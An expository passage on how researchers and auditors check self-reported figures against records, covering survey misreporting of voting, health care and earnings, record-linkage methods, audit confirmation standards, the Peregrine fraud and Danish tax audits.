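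- "Marketplace" can mean that website or the private insurance people buy through it.

Pascale and colleagues point out that such mistakes can distort totals in unexpected ways. So many Americans get insurance through an employer that even a small percentage of them reporting it as public can largely offset the number of people who fail to report being on Medicaid, the main public program for low-income families.

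Asking about the present removes most of the memory problem, but people can still misunderstand the question. When answers to a current, fairly neutral question don't match the records, the cause is probably misunderstanding (or bad records), and more time to think won't necessarily help.

### Errors that lean one way

The memory view has the most trouble explaining errors that make people look good on several different questions. Locander and colleagues, for example, found that people overreported voting and underreported drunken-driving charges. Telescoping explains that pattern no better than forgetting does, since it would raise reports of both. A defender could answer that people fill gaps in memory with what is normal for them, which is to vote and not be charged. But drunken-driving charges and bankruptcies are serious and costly, and health surveys suggest that people remember such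 events well.

The hospital studies have a similar problem. In Detroit, respondents were worse at reporting stays for embarrassing conditions under all three procedures. The National Center for Health Statistics allowed that strong emotion might distort or suppress the memory, but these stays would also go unreported if people remembered them and preferred not to discuss the illness.

Timing is a better way to tell forgetting from concealment, because only forgetting takes time. In Sudman and Bradburn's formula, forgetting reduces reporting as *t* grows, while unwillingness to answer lowers *a* from the start. The war-bond holders who denied cashing bonds within days of doing so, and the men who reported no drug use in the past six months despite positive urine tests, had very little time to forget. Forgetting is a much better explanation when someone fails to report a one-day hospital stay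 from ten months ago.

Memory errors also seem to distort research less when the subject is neutral. Zuvekas and Olin found that people in all social groups underreported medical visits, so studies of who uses health care gave much the same results with survey answers as with insurance claims. False reports of voting, by contrast, were concentrated among educated and politically interested people, though source confusion could also produce that pattern.

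If source confusion causes most false claims, they should become more common as an election recedes. Sudman and Bradburn found that voting had the largest average error of any subject they reviewed, 0.41 standard deviations toward overreporting. They blamed both social pressure and long recall periods, some as long as five years. Yet the average error fell from 0.40 for recall periods of about a month to 0.26 for periods of four to twelve months, the opposite of what source confusion predicts. The second average comes from only about five estimates from different studies, so it is weak evidence either way. Belli and colleagues later tested the idea more directly by rewording the voting question to help people separate the latest election from earlier votes and intentions.

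## The view that the records or the matching are wrong

People who attribute a mismatch to lying or forgetting assume that the record is right. Proponents of the rival view argue that many respondents who seem to have lied or forgotten answered correctly, and that the mistake lies in the file, in the search for the right file, or in the researchers' choice of whom to check. They accept that respondents sometimes err, but say that researchers introduce errors of their own while checking and then count them against the respondent. The best evidence comes from cases in which the apparent amount of misreporting changes even though the answers stay the same.

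### Samples that reveal only one kind of error

Marquis (1978) argued in *Inferring health interview response bias from imperfect record checks* that the choice of sample can determine in advance whether people seem to forget or to exaggerate. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 spent a night in hospital last year. When an interviewer asks, ten of the 100 leave the stay out, and ten of the other 900 report a stay that didn't happen.

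| | Record: hospital stay | Record: no stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a stay | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Reports no stay | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The survey gives the right total of 100, so the net bias is zero, and the gross error is only 2%. But researchers who sample from the hospital's files interview only the 100 patients. Ten don't mention the stay, so the researchers conclude that people underreport hospital stays by 10%. If they had interviewed all 1,000 people and then looked up only those who claimed a stay, they would have failed to confirm ten of the 100 claims and concluded that people overreport by 10%.

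A record check can also get the direction of the error wrong. In his contribution to *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, Marquis imagines a survey of 100 people, 60 of whom were in hospital during the survey period. Five of the 60 omit their stay, and ten of the other 40 wrongly report one, perhaps because they misdate an older stay. The survey counts five patients too many, but researchers who check only the 60 people with hospital records would report 8% underreporting.

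Marquis then sorted the published health studies by how they chose their samples. Studies that started from records of doctor visits found that people failed to report about a quarter, a third or half of the visits, depending on the study, while those that started from people's claims found overreporting. The studies that came closest to checking everyone found roughly as much underreporting as overreporting, for both doctor visits and hospital stays. The Michigan study in which respondents left out 10% of their hospital stays had started from hospital records.

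Some researchers tried to repair a claims-first check by asking about every member of a family at each hospital the family named. This finds some stays that people left out, but it misses any stay at a hospital that nobody in the family mentioned.

Few researchers have checked both kinds of error, because it is expensive. With a national sample in the United States, they would need the files of every doctor a respondent might have seen to confirm that someone who reports no visit had none. Edwards, Winn and Collins (1996), in *Evaluation of 2-week Doctor Visit Reporting in the National Health Interview Survey*, avoided this problem by interviewing 1,005 members of a health maintenance organization in Washington, D.C., which both insured and treated its members. About 78% of the members with a recorded visit in the past two weeks reported one, and 80% of those who reported a visit had one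 on record. The two errors canceled almost exactly. Checking only members with recorded visits would have shown 22% underreporting, while checking only those who reported visits would have shown 20% overreporting.

Even this result depends on the sample, because Edwards and colleagues deliberately chose many people who had just seen a doctor. By the records, 433 of the 1,005 members had a visit in the two weeks. If 78% of them reported it, that makes about 338 people, and about 84 others must have claimed a visit that the records don't show. Those 84 are 15% of the 572 members without a recorded visit. Among 1,000 people of whom only 150 had seen a doctor, the same error rates would give 117 true reports and about 125 false ones, so the survey would overstate the number of patients by more than half. That is probably too pessimistic, since 233 of the 572 had seen a doctor shortly before the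 two weeks began and could easily misdate the visit. Still, this dependence on the sample is why Moore and Marquis (2010), in *Using Administrative Record Data to Describe SIPP Response Errors*, say that researchers must observe the different errors in the correct proportions, not just include some of each.

The near-zero difference also hid opposite errors in different groups. On balance, members aged 18 to 44 overreported by about 14%, while every older group underreported by 4% to 9%. College graduates overreported by almost 11%, and people with a high school education or less underreported by about 9%. Telephone calls to the doctor had a large net underreport. Only a third of the members with a recorded call reported one, and the records confirmed the reports of 60% of all members who reported one. People do seem to forget phone calls, even in a check that can detect both overreporting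 and underreporting.

Given Marquis's criticism, the overall omission rates from records-first studies are little help in estimating net bias. The patterns within those studies are better evidence of forgetting, because random slips by respondents wouldn't explain why people left out one-day hospital stays so much more often than week-long ones.

The effect of time is harder to explain. Marquis used data from Feather's 1972 study in Saskatchewan, where a government plan insured nearly every resident, and found that both omissions and false reports were more common for hospital stays further in the past. Forgetting explains the omissions but not the false reports, which should become proportionally less common over time in Sudman and Bradburn's model. Marquis suggested that people recall or judge the details of older events less carefully and so make more mistakes of both kinds. Researchers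 who start from hospital records would notice only the omissions and attribute them to simple forgetting.

### Missed matches

To check a claim to have voted, researchers look for the respondent in a voter file, and they usually count anyone they can't find as a non-voter. Suppose that 600 people voted and 400 did not, that all 1,000 answer truthfully, and that the search misses 10% of the voters. The researchers would then count 460 people as non-voters and wrongly conclude that 60 of them had falsely claimed to vote.

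| | Found as a voter | Not found as a voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I voted" | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Says "I did not vote" | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The file now seems to hold 460 non-voters, 60 of whom (13%) truthfully say they voted. The survey also seems to overstate turnout by six points, although its figure is exactly right.

If *T* is true turnout and *q* is the share of voters whom the search misses, missed voters make up *Tq* / (1 − *T* + *Tq*) of the apparent non-voters, and they seem to be lying when they truthfully say they voted. For the same *q*, this share is much larger when turnout is high, because the search misses more voters and there are fewer true non-voters.

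| Voters missed by the search | Turnout 40% | Turnout 60% | Turnout 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 10% | 6% | 13% | 29% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% | 44% |

Each figure is the share of recorded non-voters who would appear to be lying even if everyone told the truth. In the 2008 survey that Ansolabehere and Hersh checked, 52% of people without a recorded vote claimed to have voted. To explain all of those claims, the search would have had to miss nearly one in five voters. That is a high miss rate, but a lower one could still explain some of the claims. Berent, Krosnick and Lupia attribute much of the apparent overreporting in another 2008 survey to poor records and failed matches.

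Missed matches could also explain why the false claimants in 2008 resembled real voters in education and political interest, since they may have been real voters whom Catalist had failed to find. The resemblance therefore can't show whether they were embarrassed non-voters or missed voters. Stronger evidence that non-voters made false claims is that these traits still predicted such claims among the people Catalist had found, a comparison that would exclude missed voters.

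The same arithmetic applies to AI agents' reports of their work. If a judge model overlooks some of the steps in an agent's transcript, honest reports of those steps will look like overclaims.

### False matches

Researchers can also match a respondent to somebody else's record. Marquis gives the example of a mother who reports that her son had his tonsils out, when it was her daughter. She reports the right number of hospital stays for her family. But a check that compares names finds a reported stay with no record for the son and a recorded stay with no report for the daughter, so one mistake produces two mismatches. A clerk who mixed up the children's files would cause the same two mismatches even if the mother had answered correctly.

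Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan published the standard analysis of mismatching in 1965. They showed that when every respondent is linked to some record, wrong links inflate the apparent random error in people's answers but do not change the net bias. Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 people voted and everyone tells the truth. The researchers link 50 random people to the records of 50 random others. About 30 of the 50 are voters, and 12 of those will get a non-voter's record. About 20 are non-voters, and 12 of those will get a voter's record. The check shows 12 overreports and 12 underreports, with no net bias and a gross error of 2.4%.

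According to Moore and Marquis, the estimated reliability of a yes-or-no answer falls by exactly the share of reports linked to the wrong record. If 5% of the links were wrong, the correlation between report and record would be 0.95 when the true figure is 1.

A one-sided check misses half of these errors and makes the other half look like a bias. Researchers who sampled only the 600 apparent voters would find 12 people who denied voting and none who falsely claimed to have voted, and might suspect that people are reluctant to admit voting.

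False matches make relationships in linked data look weaker than they are. Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*, consider fitting a straight line to two variables, one from each file. If a share *h* of the links are wrong and the wrong records are unrelated to the people they are linked to, the slope shrinks to 1 − *h* times its true value. With 10% wrong links, an extra year of schooling that really adds $2,000 a year to earnings would seem to add $1,800. Someone who knows *h* can divide the estimate by 1 − *h* to recover the $2,000.

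The correction is rough in practice. Neter and colleagues assumed that a person was equally likely to be matched to any wrong record in the file. Scheuren and Winkler doubt that this ever holds, since names and addresses make some wrong matches much more likely than others. For example, a man may be matched to the record of his father, who has the same name and once lived at the same address. Because fathers and sons have somewhat similar incomes and voting habits, such an error does less damage than a random one and is harder to notice.

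### Deciding which record belongs to whom

Newcombe and his collaborators developed computer matching in the 1950s, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave it a firm mathematical basis in 1969. Their method requires two probabilities for every field that two records share, such as surname or birth year.

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because of misspellings, moves and marriages.
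- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It is high for sex, where half of all strangers agree, and very low for a Social Security number.

If the two records agree on the field, the pair gets a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*). If they disagree, the weight is log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The pair's score is the sum of its weights. Because the logarithms are in base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong together.

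Take a survey respondent and a voter record with the same surname and birth year but different addresses. The probabilities below are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | agrees | log₂(950) = +9.9 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.02 | agrees | log₂(47.5) = +5.6 |
| Address | 0.80 | 0.001 | disagrees | log₂(0.20/0.999) = −2.3 |
| Total | | | | +13.1 |

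A score of 13.1 multiplies the odds of a true match by about 9,000. Whether that is enough depends on how many records the researcher searched. If the right record is among 1,000 candidates, the odds that any particular one is right start at 1 to 999.

| Candidates searched | Odds after comparing the fields | Probability of a true match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
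| 10,000 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 to 1 | 1% |

Every row compares the same pair of records. In a small town, a person with this surname and birth year is probably the respondent, who has moved. In a file of a million people, about 20 strangers share the surname and birth year, so the record most likely belongs to one of them. If the address had also agreed, the score would have been 25.1 and the match about 97% certain, even in the file of a million.

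Adding the weights treats the fields as independent, which they aren't quite. People at the same address often have the same surname, so the sum of those two weights overstates the evidence when both fields agree.

A common name also weakens the evidence. If the surname were Smith and *u* were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the odds in every row would fall to a tenth, and the probability that the match among 1,000 candidates is correct would drop from 90% to 47%. Honest people who have common names or have moved recently are therefore more likely to appear to have lied.

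Researchers using the method accept pairs that score above an upper cutoff, reject those that score below a lower one and send the rest to a person for clerical review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given limits on the two kinds of linking error, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided. Researchers still have to decide how many false matches to accept to avoid a missed one. A strict cutoff leaves some truthful voters unmatched, so they seem to have lied about voting. A lenient cutoff links some non-voters to strangers who voted, which can hide false claims as well as add random error.

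In *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, Enamorado and Imai (2020) applied a modern version of the method to two surveys on the 2016 presidential election. They searched a national file of more than 180 million records for 4,271 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES) and 64,600 respondents to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. With the invented figures above, about 3,600 strangers in a file that size would share a given respondent's surname and birth year, so a match needs much more than those two fields.

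Clerical review brought the turnout rate among ANES respondents, counted from the matched records, close to the official rate. In the other survey, where many addresses were missing or invalid, the automatic matches came close on their own and Enamorado and Imai suspect that human reviewers threw out true matches. So more careful checking doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. (Agreement with official turnout isn't proof of good matching either, because missed and false matches can cancel in the total.)

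Computers can't easily compare every respondent with every record, so researchers usually compare only pairs that share certain details. The Census Bureau did this when it checked records against its Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which asks Americans about their income and government benefits. In its main search, the Bureau compared two records only if they had the same first three ZIP code digits and similar-sounding last names. That search would have missed anyone who had moved across the state or taken a spouse's name, so the Bureau planned to repeat it with other combinations, such as sex and date of birth.

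Unlike election researchers, the Bureau had a valid Social Security number for about 95% of the respondents who had one, because the Social Security Administration had checked and corrected the numbers. These numbers are nearly unique to each person, so a wrong address or a misspelled name matters much less.

### Records that are themselves wrong

Even perfect matching doesn't help if the records are incomplete or count something different from what the survey asked about. Feather's Saskatchewan study compared people's reports of doctor visits in the past two weeks with the doctors' bills to the government health plan. The bills did not confirm 46% of the visits that people reported, while people failed to report only 14% of the visits that the bills showed. But one bill could cover a whole course of treatment, including the first visit, the tests and the follow-up, so the bills counted too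 few visits. Many respondents who seemed to overreport had probably counted correctly.

The SIPP check covered nine benefit programs in four states, and the Bureau looked for such problems before comparing reports with records. New York's file on workers' compensation (payments to people injured at work) left out an unknown number of older cases. The veterans' file left out about 1% of recipients, whose benefits went to a bank or other institution. Truthful people missing from either file would appear to have reported benefits they never received. Similarly, if an agency issued a check at the end of March and it arrived in April, a recipient who correctly said "April" would seem to be telescoping.

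Voter files lose people over time. The national file that Enamorado and Imai used, dated July 2017, listed 131 million voters in the 2016 election, about 4% fewer than the roughly 136.7 million people who had voted. States and the company that supplied the file had removed some people who had died or moved since the election, and the file left out voters living overseas. If a survey's respondents were missing at the same rate and turnout were 60%, about 6% of the apparent non-voters would be truthful voters whom no search of the file could find. The real figure should be lower, since the surveys didn't cover people living overseas.

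Six percent is too small to explain most of the false claims in the voting studies, but it is about as large as the 5% to 10% error rate that Ansolabehere and Hersh found on questions where people had little reason to lie.

### Earnings, where both sources can err

Economists have gone further than most survey researchers in dropping the assumption that records are correct. A tax or payroll record of someone's wages can leave out tips and cash jobs, and a survey question may cover last month's pay while the record covers the whole year.

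John Bound and Alan Krueger's 1991 study, which set the older standard, linked answers from the Current Population Survey to Social Security payroll records for the same people in two successive years and treated the payroll records as correct. They estimated that true differences between people accounted for 82% of the variation in men's reported earnings and 92% of the variation in women's. For year-to-year changes in earnings, the figures fell to 65% and 81%. They also found that people with low earnings tended to report too much and people with high earnings too little, a pattern economists call mean reversion.

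Mean reversion fits the views about respondents quite well. Low earners might overstate their pay out of embarrassment, and people who don't remember the exact amount might guess a more typical one.

But a few false matches produce the same pattern even when every report is accurate. Suppose that average earnings are $50,000, that everyone reports their earnings to the dollar, and that 5% of respondents are linked to a random stranger's tax record. Among people whose linked record shows $110,000, 95% report $110,000. The other 5% were matched falsely and report $50,000 on average. The group's average report is therefore $107,000, so high earners seem to understate their pay by $3,000. Where the linked record shows $10,000, the average report is $12,000, so low earners seem to overstate theirs by $2,000.

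The apparent errors are also surprisingly large, because a stranger's pay can be very far from the respondent's own. If earnings have a standard deviation of $30,000, the apparent errors will have a standard deviation of about $9,500. Most reports match the records exactly, and a few appear to be far off. A researcher who summarized these differences as a single typical error would conclude that people in general are vague about what they earn.

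Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, built a statistical model that allows for both mistaken survey answers and records matched to the wrong person. When they allowed for these false matches, most of the mean reversion in the same data went away.

Their model also needs an assumption, that a certain share of the sample has error-free earnings. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, varied this share in a new British dataset and found that the estimates were not entirely robust to it. Nobody can therefore determine the size of the survey error from the linked data alone, though this doesn't restore the older result.

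*Reconciling Reports*, a later study with linked British data, uses a more general model that allows for errors in the survey, errors in the official records, false matches, and differences between the period the survey asked about and the full year. Its estimates show no mean reversion in survey errors either. They also suggest that survey earnings, scaled up to a full year, are too low on average, which does not fit the expectation that people exaggerate their pay. Perhaps people leave out bonuses and overtime when describing their usual pay.

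A researcher with two differing reports of the same earnings can't tell from them alone which one is wrong. As Moore and Marquis explain, there are three unknowns (the true amount, the survey error and the record error) but only two measurements. A second interview or another independent source would help. Without one, the researcher has to assume something about how reliable each source is.

John Abowd and Martha Stinson made that assumption explicit in 2013. They linked jobs that people reported in SIPP to the earnings that employers reported to the tax authorities, and treated the true amount as a weighted average of the two figures. Researchers must choose the weights in advance unless somebody has audited the true amounts. If a respondent reports $52,000 and the tax record shows $48,000, for example, equal weights would put the true amount at $50,000.

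| Weight on the tax record | Assumed true earnings | Survey error | Record error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $48,000 | +$4,000 | 0 |
| 75% | $49,000 | +$3,000 | −$1,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | +$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| 0% | $52,000 | 0 | −$4,000 |

Bound and Krueger's method corresponds to the top row. Abowd and Stinson concluded that the two sources were about equally reliable, except where the Census Bureau had filled in missing months of survey earnings with its own estimates.

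A weighted average always lies between the two figures, so it is too low when both of them are. If a waiter hides $5,000 of tips from both the interviewer and the tax office, no choice of weights will recover the money. Tax evasion makes this a practical worry, and auditors have other ways of looking for unreported income.

Most validation studies still treat the record as the benchmark. Angel, Disslbacher and colleagues note that this choice reflects how much confidence researchers have in a particular dataset. Trusting the record is reasonable for a well-kept payroll file, but results from one such file may not carry over to other workers. *A Large-Scale Validation Study of Measurement Errors in Longitudinal Survey Data (2006)* covered every sector of the Danish economy from 1994 to 2001 and found much larger errors in earnings than earlier studies of single firms had. Workers at one firm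 with steady pay may find their earnings easier to report, and their employer's records may be cleaner and easier to match than a whole country's.

### People who refuse to let researchers check

Researchers often need people's permission to look at their records, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Someone who falsely claimed to have voted has an obvious reason to refuse, but so does an honest voter who dislikes sharing personal details.

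Suppose again that there are 1,000 respondents, this time 600 truthful voters, 300 truthful non-voters and 100 non-voters who claim to have voted. The true rate of false claims among non-voters is 25%. Suppose also that 90% of the truthful people agree to a check but only half of the false claimants do. If the researchers drop everyone who refused, 270 truthful non-voters and 50 false claimants remain, and the estimated rate is 16%. If they keep the refusers and count them as people without a recorded vote, there are 460 apparent non-voters, of whom 160 claim a vote, and the estimate is 35%. The second estimate is more than twice the first, although both use the same answers and the same voter file.

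Refusals to let researchers see records are hard to correct for. Researchers can compare the survey answers of people who agreed and people who refused, and give more weight to those who agreed but otherwise resemble the refusers. But without the refusers' records, they can't check whether the refusers' answers were true.

The amount of missing information varies a lot between studies. In the ANES data that Enamorado and Imai linked, 11% of respondents had not given the name they were registered to vote under, either because they said they weren't registered or didn't provide one. For these respondents, Enamorado and Imai used the name on the check that paid them for taking part, where there was one. In the Washington health study, 773 members of the main respondents' households signed permission forms, and Edwards and colleagues got usable records for 703 of them. Of the other 70, five refused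 to sign a second form and 11 did not belong to the organization. The remaining 54 had agreed to everything, but the researchers couldn't find their medical records.

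## How auditors and tax authorities treat self-reported figures

A company's accounts are also a self-report, in which managers state what the company owns, owes and has earned. When a figure doesn't match the document an auditor checks it against, the possible causes are the same as in a survey. Managers may have inflated the figure, a clerk may have made a mistake, or the document may be wrong. Auditors can ask for independent evidence without first deciding which explanation is right. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. In a footnote in its *Auditing Standards*, the PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and not to settle for unpersuasive evidence.

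### Checking what customers owe

Suppose a company's year-end accounts show that 400 customers owe it $5 million in total, a balance called accounts receivable. By publishing that figure, managers make several claims at once, which auditors call assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories:

- Existence: the debts are real.
- Completeness: the company has not left any out.
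- Valuation: the amounts are right, after allowing for customers who won't pay.
- Rights: the company still owns the debts and has not, for example, sold them to a bank.
- Presentation: the accounts classify and describe the debts properly.

Auditors need separate evidence that a customer's debt exists and that it is valued correctly. A customer can truthfully confirm owing $50,000 and be unable to pay it, so the confirmation supports the debt's existence but not its valuation.

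The auditor will rarely check all 400 balances. Suppose 20 customers owe $3 million between them and the other 380 owe $2 million. The auditor might check all of the 20 and a random 40 of the rest. If the large balances are $25,000 too high in total, that is the whole error for that group, because every balance in it was checked. If the 40 small balances add up to $200,000 and are $6,000 too high, the error is 3%, which suggests an overstatement of about $60,000 across all the small balances. The estimated overstatement for the whole account is then $85,000, subject to sampling error. If the auditor had picked the 40 because they looked suspicious, the 3% could not be used to estimate the error in the other 340, and the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from items chosen that way.

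The auditor then writes to the 60 customers. A positive confirmation request asks for a reply whether or not the customer agrees. It may state the balance or leave a blank for the customer to fill in. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the standard on confirmation, blank forms may produce more reliable evidence but fewer replies, because the customer has to do more work. A customer can easily sign a letter that already states the balance without checking it.

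A negative request asks customers to reply only if they disagree, so the auditor has to interpret missing replies. If ten of 100 balances are wrong and only three of those ten customers reply, the error rate appears to be 3%. If the company made up a customer, nobody will reply to dispute the balance. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own.

Suppose 42 of the 60 customers answer the positive requests, and 38 of those 42 agree with the company. The auditor has to look into the other four. One may have mailed a $10,000 check on December 30 that arrived on January 3, in which case neither side made a mistake. Another may have been billed twice. The auditor usually needs documents from outside the company to decide whether the accounts are wrong.

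That leaves 18 customers who did not reply. Researchers who check votes usually count a person they can't find as a non-voter, but an auditor may not count silence as agreement or as disagreement. The difference could be large here. If all 18 agree with the company, 7% of the 60 balances are in dispute, and if none do, 37% are. So the auditor writes again and then turns to what the PCAOB calls alternative procedures, such as looking for payments after the year-end. A customer who pays a $50,000 invoice in February probably owed the money in December. Shipping documents can also show that the goods left the warehouse before the year ended. (A spoken reply counts as no reply. If a customer sends the answer to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again.)

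The current confirmation standard applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It covers cash held at banks as well as receivables, and auditors can meet it by confirmation or by directly accessing the outside party's records. For receivables only, auditors may fall back on outside documents that the company received, such as purchase orders, if they know from experience that customers won't answer.

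### Why outside evidence ranks higher

In AS 1105, the PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source above evidence only from inside the company. An outsider usually gains less from a flattering figure, and managers can't easily alter a record that someone else holds. For similar reasons, the PCAOB ranks evidence auditors obtain directly above evidence they get secondhand, and original documents above copies.

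These rules distinguish a bank statement that the bank sends to the auditor from the same statement forwarded by the company's finance department. Both come from outside the company, but an employee could have edited the forwarded copy. Auditors who use such forwarded files must now find out how the company received and handled them, and must test either the files for changes or the company's controls over them. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so the first full-year audits under it are for 2026 (PCAOB, 2025).

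Gathering more evidence doesn't help if the evidence is poor. If managers are inventing sales, 50 invoices they produced themselves are no better than five, just as a larger sample doesn't correct the error in a survey where educated non-voters claim to have voted.

Outsiders can be unreliable too. A customer who owes $60,000 has little reason to correct a letter listing the debt as $50,000, and a company run by the chief executive's brother may confirm whatever he asks it to. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider whether a confirming party is objective and what might motivate its answer. Survey researchers seldom need to ask this about a county voter file, since the clerk who keeps it usually has no stake in whether a particular respondent voted.

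Auditors can't rely on even an honest outsider's reply if someone changes the question or the answer in transit, so they have to choose the items themselves and send requests and receive replies directly. They also have to look for signs of interception, such as an unsigned reply or one from a different address. If a commercial service carries the messages, auditors have to examine its safeguards and check that the audited company can't override them.

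Near the end of an audit, the chief executive and other senior managers sign a representation letter for the auditor. Among other things, they confirm that they have recorded all material transactions, have disclosed any side agreements and know of no fraud by management. The PCAOB's *AU Section 333 Management Representations*, the predecessor of the current standard AS 2805, described these representations as evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's other procedures. In AS 1105 the PCAOB also holds that asking company staff is not enough by itself, and Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) applies the same rule to written representations. The letter comes from the people who prepared the accounts, and managers willing to invent sales would presumably also sign a false letter.

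The letter does have some uses. If managers plan to close a division, there may be little other evidence of their intention, and a written statement at least prevents misunderstanding. A refusal to sign is also informative, since it normally prevents the auditor from giving the accounts a clean opinion. If other evidence contradicts one statement, the auditor has to reconsider how far to trust the rest. The cause of the error then matters, because a forged invoice casts much more doubt on all the other balances than a mistyped one does.

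### Invented items and omitted ones

A confirmation sample drawn from the company's list of debts can't reveal a debt missing from that list, which is the same limitation as in Marquis's one-sided record checks. Auditors therefore test in two directions. They look for a document behind each entry in the ledger (the company's record of its transactions) to find invented items, and for a ledger entry matching each document to find omitted ones.

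Suppose a ledger lists 1,000 sales and the warehouse has papers for 1,030 shipments.

| | In the ledger | Not in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Goods shipped | 980 | 50 |
| No goods shipped | 20 | (nothing to count) |

An auditor who checks a company's sales ledger against its shipping papers finds that 20 of the 1,000 entries, or 2%, have no shipment behind them, and concludes that the company overstates its sales. If the auditor had started from the shipping papers instead, 50 of the 1,030 shipments, or 4.9%, would have been missing from the ledger, and the company would have seemed to understate its sales. Neither test alone could show that the ledger is 30 sales too low on balance, assuming all the sales are the same size.

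The bottom right-hand cell is empty because nobody has a list of sales that neither happened nor appear in the books. An auditor therefore can't draw one random sample that covers every cell, as a survey researcher can, and has to sample both from the books and from records of actual sales.

The PCAOB's AS 1105 makes the same point more generally: the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to detect overstatement or understatement. Auditors usually choose between the two by considering what managers would gain. Most companies want to look richer, so auditors worry about invented receivables and omitted debts. To find omitted debts, an auditor may do well to write to suppliers whose balance in the ledger is zero.

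Some transactions leave neither a ledger entry nor a document. If a restaurant owner pockets cash and throws away the order slip, checking the ledger against the documents in either direction will find nothing wrong. An auditor can still compare the accounts with something physical. If a restaurant bought enough flour for 1,000 pizzas and reported selling 600, the auditor has reason to ask about the difference, although waste could explain it.

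### Forged confirmations at Peregrine

Peregrine Financial Group was an Iowa futures broker that kept its customers' money in a separate account at U.S. Bank. Its chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, told the auditor and the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, that the account held $200 million or more. The average balance since May 2005 was $15.7 million, according to *Release Number 6601-13* (2013) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets.

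An auditor should have discovered this by asking the bank. But in 2006 Wasendorf had opened a post office box in the bank's name and put its address on counterfeit bank statements, as he admitted in a confession quoted in MPR News' *Prosecutor* (2012). According to the CFTC's *Release Number 6675-13* (2013), the auditor, Veraja-Snelling, let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and decide who should receive it. They gave her the form and an envelope, and she mailed the form to the post office box. Wasendorf forged a bank employee's signature and sent the form back.

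In a record check, Peregrine's report and the forged bank record would have agreed to the dollar. Bad records in health and voting studies mostly make truthful people look wrong, whereas a forged record makes a false report look right. Counting mismatches therefore can't detect the forgery, and neither can matching reports to records more accurately.

The auditor's mistake was to take the mailing address for her request from the company she was checking. The form came back signed, so the process looked normal, and checking where the reply came from would not have helped if Wasendorf gave the same box as the return address. The present standard requires auditors to make sure that requests are properly addressed. In this case, calling a number she had found herself would probably have been enough to check the address.

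Wasendorf wrote that when banking moved online, he learned to falsify online statements too, and that regulators accepted them "without question". These statements had also passed through his hands. An auditor who logged in to the bank's own website would have seen the real balance, and the PCAOB now lists this check as an alternative when confirmation of a bank balance fails.

The fraud collapsed in July 2012 after the National Futures Association pressed Wasendorf to accept an electronic confirmation service, which he had resisted. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* relays this account from Confirmation.com, which sells the service and so has an interest in taking credit. According to Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012), the accounts held $215 million less at year-end than the forged statement showed. Wasendorf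 told investigators that the loss "exceeded $100 million", MPR News reported. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 50 years in prison.

Auditors have lost control of confirmations in audits other than Peregrine's. When the PCAOB replaced its old confirmation standard, it explained in the Federal Register (2023) that its inspectors kept finding problems in how auditors used confirmation and that it had brought enforcement cases over failures to keep control of the process.

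### Tax returns and third-party reports

Tax authorities have too many returns to write to the payer of every item. Many get the payers' figures anyway, because the law requires employers to report wages and banks to report interest. This third-party reporting lets a computer compare every return with the payers' documents. The comparison starts with the documents and checks whether the income appears on the return, which is useful because taxpayers gain by leaving income out.

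*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference such reports make. Working with the Danish tax authority, the researchers drew a stratified, representative sample of over 40,000 individual taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the other half unaudited. The gap between what people reported and what the auditors found measures evasion. The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters warning of an audit. Comparing their later tax returns shows how a past audit or the threat of a new one changes what people report.

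In the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income. The overall evasion rate was therefore roughly (0.95 × 0.3%) + (0.05 × 37%), or 2.1%, and the self-reported 5% of income accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

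Both rates come from the same country, tax authority and auditors, so a general Danish respect for the law can't explain the difference. But nobody randomly assigned people to kinds of income. A salaried nurse gets one figure from one employer, while a self-employed plumber must add up hundreds of jobs and decide which expenses count. The plumber has more chances to cheat and to make honest mistakes, and people who want to evade tax may prefer work that pays in cash. An audit finds the missing income in each case but doesn't show why it was missing.

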